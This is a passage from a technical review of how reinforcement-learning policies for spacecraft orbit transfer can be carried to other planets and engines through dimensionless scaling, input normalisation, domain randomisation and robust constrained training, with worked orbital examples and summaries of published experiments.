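- **Pull of a third body**, (μ₃/μ)(r₀/D)³, where D is its distance from the central body. This effect grows with the cube of the orbit's size, so it is over 200 times larger, relative to local gravity, at the end of a sixfold climb.
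- **Control interval**, Δt/T₀.
- **Task and limits**, such as r₂/r₀ for the target orbit and r_min/r₀ for the lowest permitted radius.
- **Noise**, in the same units as the quantity it disturbs. A navigation error of 100 m at 7,000 km corresponds to one of 53 m at 3,727 km.

For example, an operator might have a 1,000 kg spacecraft with 0.5 N of thrust and a policy trained on the 7,000 km orbit around Earth, and want to reuse both on the 3,727 km orbit around Mars. The wrapper multiplies measured positions by 1.88 and speeds by 2.23 before passing them to the network. A policy that acted every 60 seconds at Earth now acts every 71 seconds.

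The engine is too strong for the new orbit. It still gives 0.0005 m/s², but gravity is weaker there, so α rises by a factor of 2.6, from 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.6 × 10⁻⁴. At the Earth, one revolution at full thrust raises the orbit by about 5.4 km, or 0.08% of its radius. At Mars, the same thrust would raise it by 7.6 km, or 0.20%. To restore similarity, the wrapper has to treat 0.19 N as full thrust, which brings the increase back to 0.08%. The transfer then takes longer than it would under a policy trained for Mars, which could use all 0.5 N, but the wrapper reproduces the behaviour that engineers tested.

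The reverse transfer fails because a policy trained with this engine at Mars would need 1.3 N at Earth to behave the same way, and the spacecraft has only 0.5 N. An engineer who can choose the training context should therefore use the one with the smaller α.

Throttling also does not match the exhaust speed. At a specific impulse of 2,000 s, w is 2.6 at the Earth and 5.8 at Mars. A slow spiral out to 6.02 times the starting radius uses about 20% of the launch mass at the Earth but only 10% at Mars. By the end, the Mars craft has kept more of its mass, so 0.19 N accelerates it about 12% less than the same command did in training. To correct this, the wrapper can use the spare thrust, raising the thrust gradually to about 0.21 N so that the acceleration matches, and give the network the mass fraction that the craft would have had at the Earth.

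No such adjustment is possible for gravity. J₂ is about 0.00108 for the Earth and 0.00196 for Mars, so even with equal R/r₀ the flattening group is 1.8 times larger at Mars. On an orbit inclined by 45°, the equatorial bulge turns the orbital plane by about 0.34° per revolution at the Earth and 0.62° at Mars. At the equator, the difference between the two groups is about 0.1% of local gravity, which is some 18 times the acceleration from the throttled engine. Much of the extra pull cancels over a revolution, but the turning of the plane accumulates. A policy that has to reach a particular orbital plane would therefore be subject to a steady push that never occurred in training.

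The safety limit may be the easiest group to overlook. Suppose a policy learns at Earth to stay above an altitude of 200 km, which is a radius of 6,578 km, or 0.940 r₀. At Mars, the scaled policy stays above a radius of 0.940 × 3,727 km, which is only about 106 km above the surface. Orbiters have deliberately flown through the Martian atmosphere at roughly that height to slow down by drag. If the mission rule at Mars is also 200 km, a policy that descends close to its scaled limit will break the rule even though it is behaving exactly as trained.

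The direction of this error depends on the length unit. With r₀ = 7,000 km at Mars, the same floor sits about 3,200 km above the surface, which is safe but wasteful. An operator could make a 200 km floor match exactly by starting from an orbital radius of 3,827 km instead of 3,727 km. But the planet's radius would then no longer be the same fraction of the orbital radius, because choosing one length can fix only one of the several length ratios in an orbit transfer.

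### Training a policy in dimensionless variables

Charvet and colleagues apply scaling from the start of training. They extend a contextual Markov decision process with an invertible map Φ, which depends on the context and turns states and actions into dimensionless groups. The result is a dimensionless Markov decision process, or Π-MDP. At each step, Φ makes the measured state dimensionless, the policy chooses a dimensionless action, and the inverse map turns that action into a force or torque for the real system.

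Their learning algorithm, Π-PILCO, adapts PILCO, an existing method that needs little data. The algorithm fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction, to the transitions seen so far. It then improves the policy on trajectories the model predicts, runs the improved policy to collect another episode, and refits the model. In Π-PILCO, both the model and the policy use dimensionless variables. The policy is a small network with one layer of radial basis functions.

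Charvet and colleagues trained their policies on one pendulum, 1 m long with a mass of 1 kg, and one cartpole, a cart that moves sideways to balance a pole hinged to it. They describe varying length and mass between 0.5 and 1.5 times the training values, with no further training. The ordinary policy worked on a sizeable range of pendulums, which they attribute to the probabilistic model. The dimensionless policy worked on more, including masses of up to 2.4 kg on pendulums shorter than 0.9 m. It also worked on a much wider range of cartpole lengths and masses than the ordinary policy.

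They counted an episode as a success if the velocities were almost zero at the last step, and averaged over 100 episodes. They added this measure because return penalises a controller that settles slowly or slightly off target. As stated, however, the definition would also count a pendulum hanging motionless at the bottom as a success.

To sum up performance over many contexts, they define the controllable area:

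S(κ) = area of the set of contexts c in which R(c) ≥ κR*.

R(c) is the policy's return in context c, R* is its optimal return, and κ is a fraction between 0 and 1. The area was much larger for the dimensionless policy, for both pole length and pole mass. The paper includes no safety cost, but its measure would also be useful for safety. Replacing the condition on return with "expected cost at most d" would give the area in which a policy stays within its budget.

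Most of the test systems were probably not similar to the training system, because the context contains only length, mass and gravity. If the torque limit stays fixed while the pendulum gets heavier, its ratio to MgL falls. The ratio of the cart's mass to the pole's also changes if only the pole's mass varies. The gains therefore come from matching only some of the dimensionless groups, a case Girard's theorem doesn't cover.

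The paper's formulas need a units check before reuse, because some of the groups are not dimensionless as printed. For the cartpole, the paper gives the angular speed group as θ̇√(g/L), which has units of 1/s², instead of θ̇√(L/g). It gives the cart's speed as ẋ/L, which has units of 1/s, instead of ẋ/√(gL). The appendix gives the pendulum's torque as u/(Mg), which has units of length, because the derivation treats the torque as a force. The correct group is u/(MgL).

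These errors would matter in code. In the training context, a wrong group only multiplies the input by a constant, so training would look normal. On a pole 1.5 times longer, all natural speeds of rotation fall by a factor of √1.5. The correct group cancels this change, but the printed one applies it a second time, so the network would receive a speed one third too low. The paper has no working link to its code, so it is unclear which form the experiments used. A simple test for such errors is to express the same physical state in metres and then in feet, and check that the network's inputs stay the same.

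Charvet and colleagues say the method's main weakness is that the context must be measured throughout deployment. For orbit transfer, this is less of a problem when the planet changes than when the spacecraft does. Mission planners know μ for the Earth and Mars very accurately, so the units V₀ and T₀ are reliable. An engine that has lost 5% of its thrust changes α without changing these units, so the wrapper keeps scaling as before.

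### Rescaling a policy that already exists

A policy doesn't have to be trained in dimensionless variables, because the wrapper can be added to a finished network. In *Zero-Shot Policy Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Buckingham's Pi Theorem*, Pascoa, Lalonde and Girard (2025) compared scaled policies with the same policies used unchanged, which they call naive transfer. They define the distance between two contexts as the Euclidean distance between their vectors of dimensionless groups, so dynamically similar contexts, whose groups are equal, are at distance zero.

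In tests on a simulated pendulum, mass, length and torque limit varied by a factor of up to ten in either direction. The scaled policy was optimal in similar contexts, as the theorem predicts. In other contexts it was not optimal but still did better than naive transfer. Excess torque did not harm either policy. This is encouraging for a spacecraft with thrust to spare, though the pendulum has no further limit to overshoot once it reaches the top.

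They then trained a neural network in simulation and ran it on a real pendulum built from a motor, a carbon tube and movable weights. The training case had a torque limit of 1.6 N·m, or 0.41 times mgl. They built two other pendulums with the same ratio of torque limit to mgl, one lighter and shorter and one heavier and longer, and several with different ratios. The scaled policy again earned more reward over a wider range of contexts.

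Their largest test used an expert policy that others had trained for Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot. They scaled mass and leg length between half and double the original values. When the whole robot scaled together, the policy performed as well as on the original. They also varied body length separately. The wrapper takes its units from mass, gravity and one leg length, which a longer body doesn't change, so it makes no correction for body length. The wrapped policy still did better than naive transfer overall, because the scaling brought the robot closer to the original in other respects.

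This explains why scaling could not have prevented the failure on Half-Cheetah when Vernade and colleagues halved its joint damping. Damping has its own dimensionless group, b/(m√(l₀³g)), where b is the damping coefficient and l₀ the leg length. Halving b halves the group but does not change mass, length or gravity, so the scaled policy would be identical to the naive one and would fail in the same way.

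Pascoa and colleagues point out that rewards can be compared between policies in the same context, but not across contexts that are not similar. They also did not measure safety cost, and the naive policy is a weak baseline for deciding whether to fly a policy.

### Scaling limits and time steps too

Model predictive control (MPC) includes the limits as explicit constraints, which makes their role easier to see. At every step, an MPC controller uses a model to plan a short sequence of actions that respects the constraints, carries out the first action and plans again. In *Direct transfer of optimized controllers to similar systems using dimensionless MPC*, Kir Hromatko, Sawant and colleagues (2025) made the whole planning problem dimensionless: states, actions, disturbances, cost, constraints and the time step. They call two Markov decision processes similar if all of these agree in dimensionless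 form, and note that this may require a different sampling time.

In their cartpole test, reinforcement learning trains a neural network that sets the target angle for an MPC controller. After a fixed number of samples, they switched from a system with a 0.8 m pole to a dynamically similar one with a 0.1 m or 5 m pole. Because they kept gravity and the friction coefficient fixed, similarity requires the 5 m system to have a cart and pole 2.5 times as heavy, a control step 2.5 times as long and a track 6.25 times as long. The dimensionless controller kept improving after the switch, but the ordinary controller's performance fell almost to its starting level. Even after full training, the ordinary controller failed to swing the pole up when the scale changed slightly.

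They also tuned a controller for a 43-gram model race car in 50 trials and applied it to a simulated 1,500 kg car, which completed a scaled-up track on the first attempt. In both tests, the simulator and the planner used the same equations, and the large system had exactly the parameters that similarity requires. The results therefore confirm the algebra but don't show how much mismatch the controller can tolerate. The paper suggests estimating this with a sensitivity analysis for each group.

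*Dual-Actuation Emulation of Scaled Relative Orbital Dynamics on a Free-Flyer* (Krantz, Roque and colleagues, 2026) reports a hardware test that includes some mismatch. A 19 kg robot floating on air bearings reproduced the motion of one spacecraft near another on a laboratory floor. When the target is on a circular orbit and the other craft is close by, gravity enters the equations of relative motion only through the orbital rate n, which is 1/T₀. Time can therefore run faster in the laboratory if all the other quantities are rescaled to match.

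The floor experiment shortened time by a factor of 50, lengths by 100 and mass by 8, so a 100-minute orbit took two minutes. Dividing forces by 8 × 100/50² = 0.32 makes them about three times larger, so a thrust of 50 mN in orbit becomes about 160 mN on the floor. Actuator limits scale by the same factor. Because time is scaled by 50, a controller that would act every five seconds in orbit acts ten times a second on the floor. Propellers supply the orbital accelerations that the floor lacks, while the controller under test works in orbital units and fires compressed-air thrusters.

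The controller held three positions from which the spacecraft would naturally drift, then followed two natural relative orbits with almost no thrust. On those orbits, its tracking error stayed below 3 m at orbital scale, equivalent to 3 cm on the floor. The same controller stayed within 20 cm in a simulator with full orbital dynamics and no disturbances. Krantz and colleagues attribute most of the remaining error on the floor to imperfect air bearings and to differences between model and robot, which do not scale. The controller used MPC rather than a learned policy, but Girard's theorem applies equally to both.

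### Similar equations, unfamiliar inputs

Scaling can remove μ and still leave the network outside its training data, because that data covers only limited ranges of the dimensionless inputs. The best example is a set of neural networks that predict fuel use and minimum transfer time for low-thrust transfers, from *Pretrained Approximators for Low-Thrust Trajectory Cost and Reachability* (Zhang, Acciarini and colleagues, 2026). These networks help plan transfers and do not control the spacecraft, but they use the same scaled equations as above.

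A transfer has 17 input numbers: position and velocity at both ends, flight time, launch mass, thrust, specific impulse and μ. Physical scaling removes three of them. Rotating every transfer so that it starts on the x-axis and ends in the xy-plane removes another three, leaving 11. After training on up to about 100 million trajectories, the network for transfers of less than one revolution predicted the final mass with a mean relative error of 0.014%. Zhang and colleagues say the networks can be used around any central body without retraining.

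That claim assumes point-mass gravity. A flattened planet has a preferred axis, so we can no longer rotate a transfer freely, and J₂(R/r₀)² would have to be an input again.

It also holds only within the range of the training data. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, the training set covers thrust accelerations from 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 0.012 m/s², which correspond to α between about 0.0004 and 2. The 1,000 kg spacecraft with half a newton of thrust has an α of 0.00006 on its 7,000 km orbit around the Earth and 0.00016 at full thrust around Mars, both below that range. The networks cover at most four revolutions, while the spiral from 7,000 to 42,164 km takes about 630. The network would therefore be extrapolating around either planet, even though the equations are the same as in training.

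## Normalising network inputs with training statistics

Most reinforcement learning code also normalises each network input statistically, by subtracting its training mean and dividing by its training standard deviation. This speeds up training. The resulting numbers have no units, so statistical normalisation is easy to confuse with physical scaling, but it involves no physics and doesn't adapt a policy to another planet. In some cases it gives a dangerous state the same inputs as a harmless one.

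### Running means and variances

On a circular orbit 9,000 km from the centre of the Earth, a spacecraft moves at 6.65 km/s. If a network receives these two numbers directly, the first-layer weights on the radius get gradients about 1,350 times larger than the weights on the speed, because each weight's gradient is proportional to the input it multiplies. A step size that suits one group of weights is therefore wrong for the other.

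Normalisation replaces each input x with

z = (x − x̄)/σ,

where x̄ is its mean and σ its standard deviation. *How to Make Deep RL Work in Practice* (2020) gives two reasons why this helps. Weights can change sign more easily when the inputs average zero, and they learn at similar rates when the inputs have equal spreads. The choice can change what the policy learns as well as how fast. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the common training algorithm PPO can produce qualitatively different policies in the same environment with and without normalisation.

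The mean and spread are not available in advance, because the data depend on where the policy goes, and that changes as it learns. Programs therefore keep running estimates, usually with Welford's algorithm of 1962. *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works* (2024) writes out the update for the n-th observation:

x̄ₙ = x̄ₙ₋₁ + (xₙ − x̄ₙ₋₁)/n

pₙ = pₙ₋₁ + (xₙ − x̄ₙ₋₁)(xₙ − x̄ₙ)

σₙ² = pₙ/(n − 1).

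Both x̄ and p start at zero, and σ² is 1 until the second observation.

Suppose the simulator visits circular orbits with radii of 7,000, 8,000 and 9,000 km. After two observations, the mean radius is 7,500 km and p, the sum of squared deviations from the mean, is 500,000. The third observation raises the mean to 8,000 km and adds 1,500 × 1,000 to p, which makes it 2,000,000, so the standard deviation σ is 1,000 km. The speeds are 7.55, 7.06 and 6.65 km/s, with a mean of 7.09 and a standard deviation of 0.45. The network therefore receives the third orbit's radius and speed as 1.00 and −0.98 instead of 9,000 and 6.65.

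An input that hardly varies causes trouble because its σ is close to zero. One team in *Learning to Run challenge solutions* (2018), which had to make a simulated human body run, found that some inputs barely changed at first. When they did change, dividing by a tiny σ produced huge values that saturated the network, so the team abandoned automatic normalisation and scaled every input by hand. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) instead divides by at least 0.001. The effect of this minimum depends on the units, since 0.001 is one metre for a position in kilometres but about 150,000 km for a position in astronomical units (AU, the Earth–Sun distance).

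Programs often clip the result as well. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *NASDAQ*, limit it to the range from −10 to 10.

These safeguards may well fail when the input is a physical parameter. Suppose a designer adds maximum thrust as an input but trains with only one engine, of 0.5 N. The normalised input is then always zero, so the weights attached to it get no gradient and keep their random starting values. If the engine weakens to 0.475 N, dividing the difference of −0.025 N by the floor of 0.001 gives −25, which is clipped to −10, and the network multiplies that by the untrained weights. An engine at 0.4 N would also give −10.

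### Why this is not physical scaling

The table shows the network's inputs before clipping on three circular starting orbits, assuming that longer training ends with the same statistics as the three orbits above.

| Starting orbit | Radius and speed | After physical scaling | After training statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth, 7,000 km | 7,000 km, 7.55 km/s | 1, 1 | −1.0, 1.0 |
| Mars, 7,000 km | 7,000 km, 2.47 km/s | 1, 1 | −1.0, −10.3 |
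| Mars, 3,727 km | 3,727 km, 3.39 km/s | 1, 1 | −4.3, −8.2 |

Physical scaling computes its units from the μ and r₀ of the current orbit, so equivalent states in different orbits give the network the same inputs. The training statistics x̄ and σ instead describe the states that the simulator visited. They change if the designer adds higher starting orbits, even though the physics is the same, and the stored values stay fixed if the spacecraft goes to Mars, where the physics is different.

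Normalising the inputs also does not rescale the policy's actions. A policy that learned to command a burn of 2.34 km/s around the Earth still outputs kilometres per second, and one that outputs a fraction of maximum thrust still controls the same engine. The wrapper in the previous section, by contrast, converted both states and actions.

The two operations work well together if the designer first divides by physical units and then applies fixed training statistics to the resulting dimensionless numbers. Two dynamically similar spacecraft still produce equal inputs, because the same statistics are applied to the same numbers. The network also gets balanced inputs, which help it learn.

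### Frozen, updated or recomputed statistics

Freezing x̄ and σ when training ends is the obvious choice, because the network and its normalisation then remain the same function that engineers tested. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends freezing the preprocessing and validating it on scenarios held back from training.

With frozen statistics, new physics can push the normalised inputs far outside the trained range. In the example, normalised speeds ran from about −1 to 1 in training, but the speed on the 7,000 km Mars orbit normalises to −10.3. Clipping it to −10 hardly helps, because −10 is also far from anything in the training data.

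Clipping can also merge states that require different actions. With these statistics, every speed below 2.59 km/s becomes −10. At 7,000 km from the centre of Mars, a spacecraft moving horizontally at 2.47 km/s is on a circular orbit, while one moving horizontally at 1.9 km/s is on course to hit the planet. Both states give the inputs −1 and −10, so a policy with only these two inputs issues the same command for both. A tighter limit would keep inputs closer to the training data but merge more states.

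**Updating the statistics in flight** keeps inputs nearer to zero, but it changes the controller over time even though the network's weights stay fixed. If the spacecraft stays in the 9,000 km orbit and observes its radius once a minute, with older observations fading over an effective window of 200,000 observations, the new orbit accounts for half of the weight in the statistics 96 days after arrival. The mean has then risen to 8,500 km and σ has fallen to 866 km, so the input for 9,000 km has dropped from 1.00 to 0.58. After 320 days it is 0.23. By then a deviation of 100 km changes the input by 0.23 instead of 0.10, so the policy responds more than twice as strongly if its output varies linearly with that input.

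A plain running mean drifts more slowly after a long training run because each new observation has a weight of only 1/n, where n is the number of observations so far. In both cases, the commands affect which states the spacecraft visits, and those states affect later commands through the statistics. Because the statistics keep changing, a test on the first day doesn't cover how the controller behaves three months later.

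**Recomputing the statistics for the target** converts the inputs correctly if every state in the target is a scaled copy of a state in the source. The mean and standard deviation then scale by the same factor, which cancels in z. For the 3,727 km orbit around Mars, the starting inputs would return to −1.0 and 1.0. But the actions would remain in their old units, and the engineer would need data from suitable flights around Mars before having a policy that can fly them.

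If the target system is not a scaled copy of the training system, recomputing the statistics hides the difference. Suppose a weak engine keeps a spacecraft around the Earth lower than planned, so that its mean radius is 7,500 km instead of 8,000 km, with the same σ of 1,000 km. At a radius of 6,600 km, about 220 km above the surface, the normalised input would be −1.4 with the frozen training statistics but −0.9 with the recomputed ones. In training, −0.9 corresponded to an altitude of about 720 km, so the policy issues the commands it learned for an orbit 500 km higher. A monitor that reads the normalised inputs cannot detect the shift either, because recomputing always sets their mean to 0 and their standard deviation to 1.

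Software should therefore check constraints in physical units, using the state before it is normalised and clipped. A minimum altitude of 200 km corresponds to a radius of 6,578 km, which the original statistics normalise to −1.42. If a programmer stored the limit as −1.42 and the mean then moved to 7,500 km, the limit would move to 6,078 km, which is 300 km below the Earth's surface. The cost that counts violations during training should also be computed from the unnormalised, unclipped state. An alarm for unfamiliar inputs can still use frozen statistics, as long as it reads the values before clipping.

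No published experiment appears to compare frozen with updated statistics under changed dynamics. The closest is an ablation in *SimBa* (2024), which proposes a network design for reinforcement learning. The ablation compared normalisation methods on difficult simulated control tasks, with five training runs each. Statistics fixed after the first 5,000 steps did slightly worse than running statistics, but fixed statistics from an expert's data did as well as running ones. Fixing the statistics therefore did no harm when they described states that a competent policy visits.

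*SimBa* also tested a version that stored observations after normalising them. Because the statistics kept changing, identical observations were stored with different values, which made learning less consistent. These results all come from training under unchanged dynamics. A direct test for transfer would run one trained policy in the same changed context with frozen, updated and recomputed statistics, and count the violations in each case.

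### SARON, a method built for training

Liu and colleagues recently proposed SARON (Shift-Adaptive Robust Observation Normalization) to improve on running statistics. They were responding to a problem with OFENet, an older method that improves learning by also training a network to predict the next observation. OFENet adds up the squared prediction errors in raw units, so inputs with wide ranges dominate the loss. Its prediction loss was 0.16 on the simulated Half-Cheetah but 139 on a humanoid and 272 on a running dog, which it barely learned to control. Unscaled orbital states would cause the same problem.

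At the end of each episode, SARON computes the mean a and the mean square b of every input, and adds them to moving averages:

A ← βA + (1 − β)a, B ← βB + (1 − β)b.

Both averages start at zero, so after k updates SARON divides them by 1 − βᵏ to correct the bias. It then uses A as the mean and √(B − A²) as the standard deviation, and clips the normalised inputs at ±10. With the chosen β, the influence of older episodes fades over roughly 200,000 observations. SARON also skips the update after an episode with an abnormally low return, judged by the interquartile range of recent returns, because such episodes probably result from random exploration.

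Liu and colleagues tested SARON on 5 locomotion tasks from the Gym benchmark and 28 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, with five training runs per task. They compared it with ordinary running statistics, with and without an added task of predicting the next normalised observation. The Gym scores are multiples of a baseline algorithm's score, and the Control Suite scores are out of 1,000.

| Normalisation | Prediction task | Gym, mean | Control Suite, mean |
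|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 1.29 | 593 |
| Running statistics | No | 1.63 | 713 |
| SARON | No | 1.55 | 744 |
| Running statistics | Yes | 1.75 | 773 |
| SARON | Yes | 1.79 | 805 |

Using any normalisation made the biggest difference. SARON's advantage over ordinary running statistics is smaller, and on Gym it reverses when there is no prediction task. The 32-point gain in the last two rows depends heavily on one task, a cartpole swing-up with rare rewards. The score on that task rose from 174 to 827, which adds 23 points to the average. The confidence interval for running statistics on the same task was wide, from 0 to 500.

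Adding SARON to OFENet raised the Control Suite average from 567 to 587, but scores on all four dog tasks fell sharply. The standing score, for example, dropped from 347 to 28. Liu and colleagues did not test the exclusion of low-return episodes separately, so its contribution is unknown.

SARON was designed for training rather than safe deployment. The "shift" in its name refers to the change in visited states as the policy learns and explores. The dynamics stayed the same within each task, and the experiments measured return but no safety cost. In deployment, a low return may mean that something has gone wrong, and SARON would leave those flights out of its statistics. However, it still adds the returns of skipped episodes to its list of recent returns, so if returns stayed low, SARON would eventually treat them as normal and include those flights. A long orbit transfer is also a single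 episode, so SARON would not update its statistics until the flight was over.

The formula for σ can also lose precision on orbital data, because it subtracts two nearly equal numbers. For a radius near 7,000 km in metres, B and A² are both about 4.9 × 10¹³. Single-precision numbers of that size are about four million apart, but a standard deviation of 1 km corresponds to a variance of only one million. Rounding can therefore make the computed variance zero or even negative. Welford's algorithm avoids this problem, and so does working in physical units centred on the expected orbit.

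In *ProDVI*, a later paper from the same group, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) show how normalised inputs lose their physical meaning. They ask a language model to write a rough physics program for a robot. They then run the program on random numbers from a standard normal distribution instead of real observations, and pretrain a network on the output. They acknowledge that the learned dynamics may be wrong in the normalised space and rely on later training with real transitions to correct them, but a policy in zero-shot transfer gets no such correction.

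### What spacecraft policies receive as inputs

Designers of spacecraft policies often scale inputs with fixed constants instead of training statistics. Hamilton, Dunlap and Hobbs (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Observation Space Design Choices on Training Reinforcement Learning*, studied a small spacecraft that flies around another to inspect 99 points on its surface. They divided positions in metres by 100 and multiplied speeds in metres per second by 2, so that most values fell between −1 and 1. Their speed factor fits the expected range of motion and implies a unit of 0.5 m/s, whereas a physical unit for a distance of 100 m would be 100 m times the orbital rate, or about 0.10 m/s.

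Their experiments varied which inputs the policy received but not how they were normalised. They trained ten policies for each combination of three extra inputs: the number of points inspected so far, the Sun's angle, and the direction to the nearest cluster of uninspected points. With position and velocity alone, policies inspected every point in 83% of episodes but used 13.6 m/s of delta-v. Adding the Sun's angle and the direction lowered the success rate to 71% but cut delta-v to 3.2 m/s and gave the highest reward. When only the count of inspected points was added, policies succeeded in 4% of episodes and used 56 m/s. Because an extra input can make a policy worse, there is reason to test any physical parameter before adding it to the inputs.

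Hamilton and colleagues also moved the origin of the coordinates from the inspected spacecraft to the one the policy controls. Final performance changed little, with success rates of 71% and 74% when all inputs used the same frame. They suggest that the network quickly learned to compensate because the transformation is linear. Rescaling inputs is also linear, so a network can adjust to different scaling constants during training. After training, its weights are fixed, so changing the constants at deployment changes its commands.

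*Feature Engineering for Low-Thrust Trajectory Optimization* (Riha, 2023) varied the scaling itself, but its networks learned from optimal Earth–Mars transfers rather than by trial and error. The thesis compared nine ways of describing the spacecraft's state, with and without units. Proper scaling mattered, but no other transformation or additional input reliably helped.

Two recent orbit policies also use fixed physical constants to scale their inputs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Massively Parallel Simulation for Low-Thrust Multi-Revolution Rendezvous* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy to meet another satellite in low Earth orbit. The policy receives orbital elements, which describe the size, shape and orientation of an orbit, instead of raw position and velocity. It receives size as the semi-latus rectum p (the radius, for a circular orbit) divided by the Earth's radius.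 The other elements are already pure numbers. For the policy's own satellite, p starts between about 1.06 and 1.31 Earth radii, so this input does not have a mean of zero or a spread of one.

These inputs help with transfer because the code that computes p and the eccentricity from position and velocity uses μ, which can be set to the new planet's value. With the μ and radius of Mars, the circular 3,727 km orbit gives p = 1.10, the same as the 7,000 km orbit around the Earth. If a programmer forgot to replace the Earth's constants, the Mars orbit would give p = 0.06 and an eccentricity of 0.89.

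Even with correct inputs, the policy would not transfer exactly. Its thrust and its 800-second decision interval would also need rescaling, as in the earlier Mars example.

*Combining Supervised Pretraining and Reinforcement Learning for Scalable Low-Thrust Trajectory Design* (Schmidt, 2026) trained policies for transfers around the Sun. The network receives ten numbers: distance from the Sun, the sine and cosine of the position angle, radial and tangential speed, mass, three numbers for the target orbit, and the time left. Distances are in AU, speeds are in multiples of Earth's orbital speed, and mass is a fraction of launch mass. Schmidt chose these units for numerical stability and because networks often train better on inputs of similar size.

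Using 1 AU as the unit of length for every flight, instead of the radius of each starting orbit, means the network has to learn both a transfer from 1 to 1.2 AU and one from 1.25 to 1.5 AU, even though they have the same shape. But the engine's maximum acceleration at launch is always about 0.067 in these units, so the network doesn't need it as an input. That holds only while the thrust remains 1.33 N and the launch mass 3,366 kg. If the engine delivered 10% less thrust, none of the ten inputs would directly reflect the change. The same is true of Wu and colleagues' policy, whose inputs include neither mass nor maximum thrust.

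## Training over a range of physical parameters

In domain randomisation, the simulator starts each episode by drawing the physical parameters at random from a distribution the designer has chosen, and one policy is trained to do well across all of them. If the distribution includes weak engines, the policy can learn to cope with a weak engine even if it has no input for engine thrust.

Physical scaling leaves fewer parameters to sample, because the simulator can vary the dimensionless groups instead of μ, thrust and mass separately. For example, if one policy has to fly the 1,000 kg spacecraft with 0.5 N of thrust on both the 7,000 km Earth orbit and the 3,727 km Mars orbit, training has to cover α from 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ and w from 2.6 to 5.8, as well as ranges for flattening, drag and the limits.

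Training in many contexts doesn't make a policy safe in each of them, though. That depends on how the objective combines their costs.

### Average, worst case and in between

Let J_ξ and C_ξ be a policy's expected return and expected cost in context ξ. Standard domain randomisation with a safety budget uses averages:

maximise E_ξ[J_ξ] subject to E_ξ[C_ξ] ≤ d.

This keeps the average cost across a large fleet within the limit if the spacecraft's parameters follow the training distribution, but an individual spacecraft can still exceed it.

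A robust constrained MDP uses the worst case over a parameter set Ξ:

maximise min_ξ J_ξ subject to max_ξ C_ξ ≤ d, for ξ in Ξ.

This keeps the expected cost within budget in every context in Ξ, however unlikely. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to the theory, describes such a set as containing all the transition probabilities that are plausible given the available data. The objective does not guarantee this for contexts outside Ξ.

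Risk measures lie between these extremes:

maximise ρ⁺[J_ξ] subject to ρ[C_ξ] ≤ d.

Here ρ is an average that gives extra weight to contexts with high costs, and ρ⁺ is an average that gives extra weight to contexts with low returns. One common choice is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst fraction of contexts. Another is the Wang transform, which replaces the probability u of the worst outcomes with Φ(Φ⁻¹(u) + η), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and η sets the degree of caution.

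Suppose 95% of the engines in the training distribution are healthy and 5% are weak. A policy never takes the spacecraft below the minimum altitude with a healthy engine, but always does with a weak one. Each flight that breaks the limit has a cost of 1, and the cost budget is 0.1.

| Quantity limited | Value | Within budget? |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all engines | 0.05 | Yes |
| Wang transform, η = 0.75 | 0.19 | No |
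| CVaR, worst tenth of engines | 0.50 | No |
| Worst case | 1.00 | No |

The average is half the budget, but an operator whose spacecraft has the weak engine will see a violation on every flight. CVaR detects the problem here because weak engines make up half of the worst tenth of cases. If only 0.5% of engines were weak, the CVaR would be 0.05 and the policy would pass.

### Why the worst case is hard to train for

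Most robust algorithms assume that the worst dynamics can be chosen separately for each state and action, an assumption called rectangularity. This makes the problem manageable because an algorithm can work out the worst case one step at a time, but it also allows combinations of dynamics that no real spacecraft would experience.

For example, suppose a spacecraft on the 7,000 km orbit speeds up by 10 m/s and, one revolution later, slows down by 10 m/s at the same point. An engine that is always 5% too strong delivers 10.5 m/s both times, so the errors cancel. A rectangular set also allows an engine that is 5% too strong for the first burn and 5% too weak for the second. The spacecraft then keeps an extra 1 m/s, which raises the opposite side of its orbit by about 3.7 km. A policy trained against this set has to keep a safety margin for an error that a constant fault can't produce. That margin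 is useful only if the engine's error varies during the flight.

Adding a safety budget causes another difficulty. Many CMDP solvers are primal-dual methods, which train the policy to maximise reward minus a weight times cost, and raise the weight while the policy is over budget. For ordinary CMDPs, theory supports this approach because strong duality holds under mild conditions. This means that, with the right weight, the best value of the weighted problem equals the best value of the constrained one. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* that strong duality can fail in the robust case, using a counterexample with only two states, two actions and one uncertain transition probability.

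A primal-dual method may therefore miss the best policy that meets the budget, although Ma and colleagues note that the duality gap does not rule out convergence, and that another group has proved strong duality for a different class of policies. Ma and colleagues instead adapt CRPO, which does not use Lagrange multipliers. CRPO checks the estimated cost before each update, then lowers the cost if it is over budget and raises the reward otherwise. They tested their robust version on a gridworld and on mountain car, a standard toy problem, both far simpler than an orbit transfer.

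### Risk measures in practice

*Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Queeney and Benosman, 2023) proposes RAMU, a method that applies a risk measure at every step and needs only one training environment. RAMU takes a recorded move from state s to state s′ and makes five altered copies, stretching or shrinking the change in each coordinate by up to 20%. A network estimates the future cost from each altered state, and RAMU averages the five estimates, giving higher costs more weight. With the Wang transform at η = 0.75, the weights from the highest cost estimate to the lowest are 46%, 23%, 15%, 10% and 6%. For returns, the lowest estimate gets the most weight.

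RAMU was compared with other methods on five simulated tasks whose physical parameters changed at test time. The table shows reward and cost relative to standard safe reinforcement learning. The adversarial method trains a second policy to raise the cost and lets it choose 5% of the actions during training.

| Training method | Policies within budget | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard safe learning | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
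| Domain randomisation, parameter varied in the test | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| Domain randomisation, a different parameter | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| RAMU, plain average | 74% | 1.05 | 0.67 |
| RAMU, Wang transform | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| Adversarial training | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |

Domain randomisation barely helped when it varied the wrong parameter. A policy trained with random thrust may therefore gain little protection against unexpected drag.

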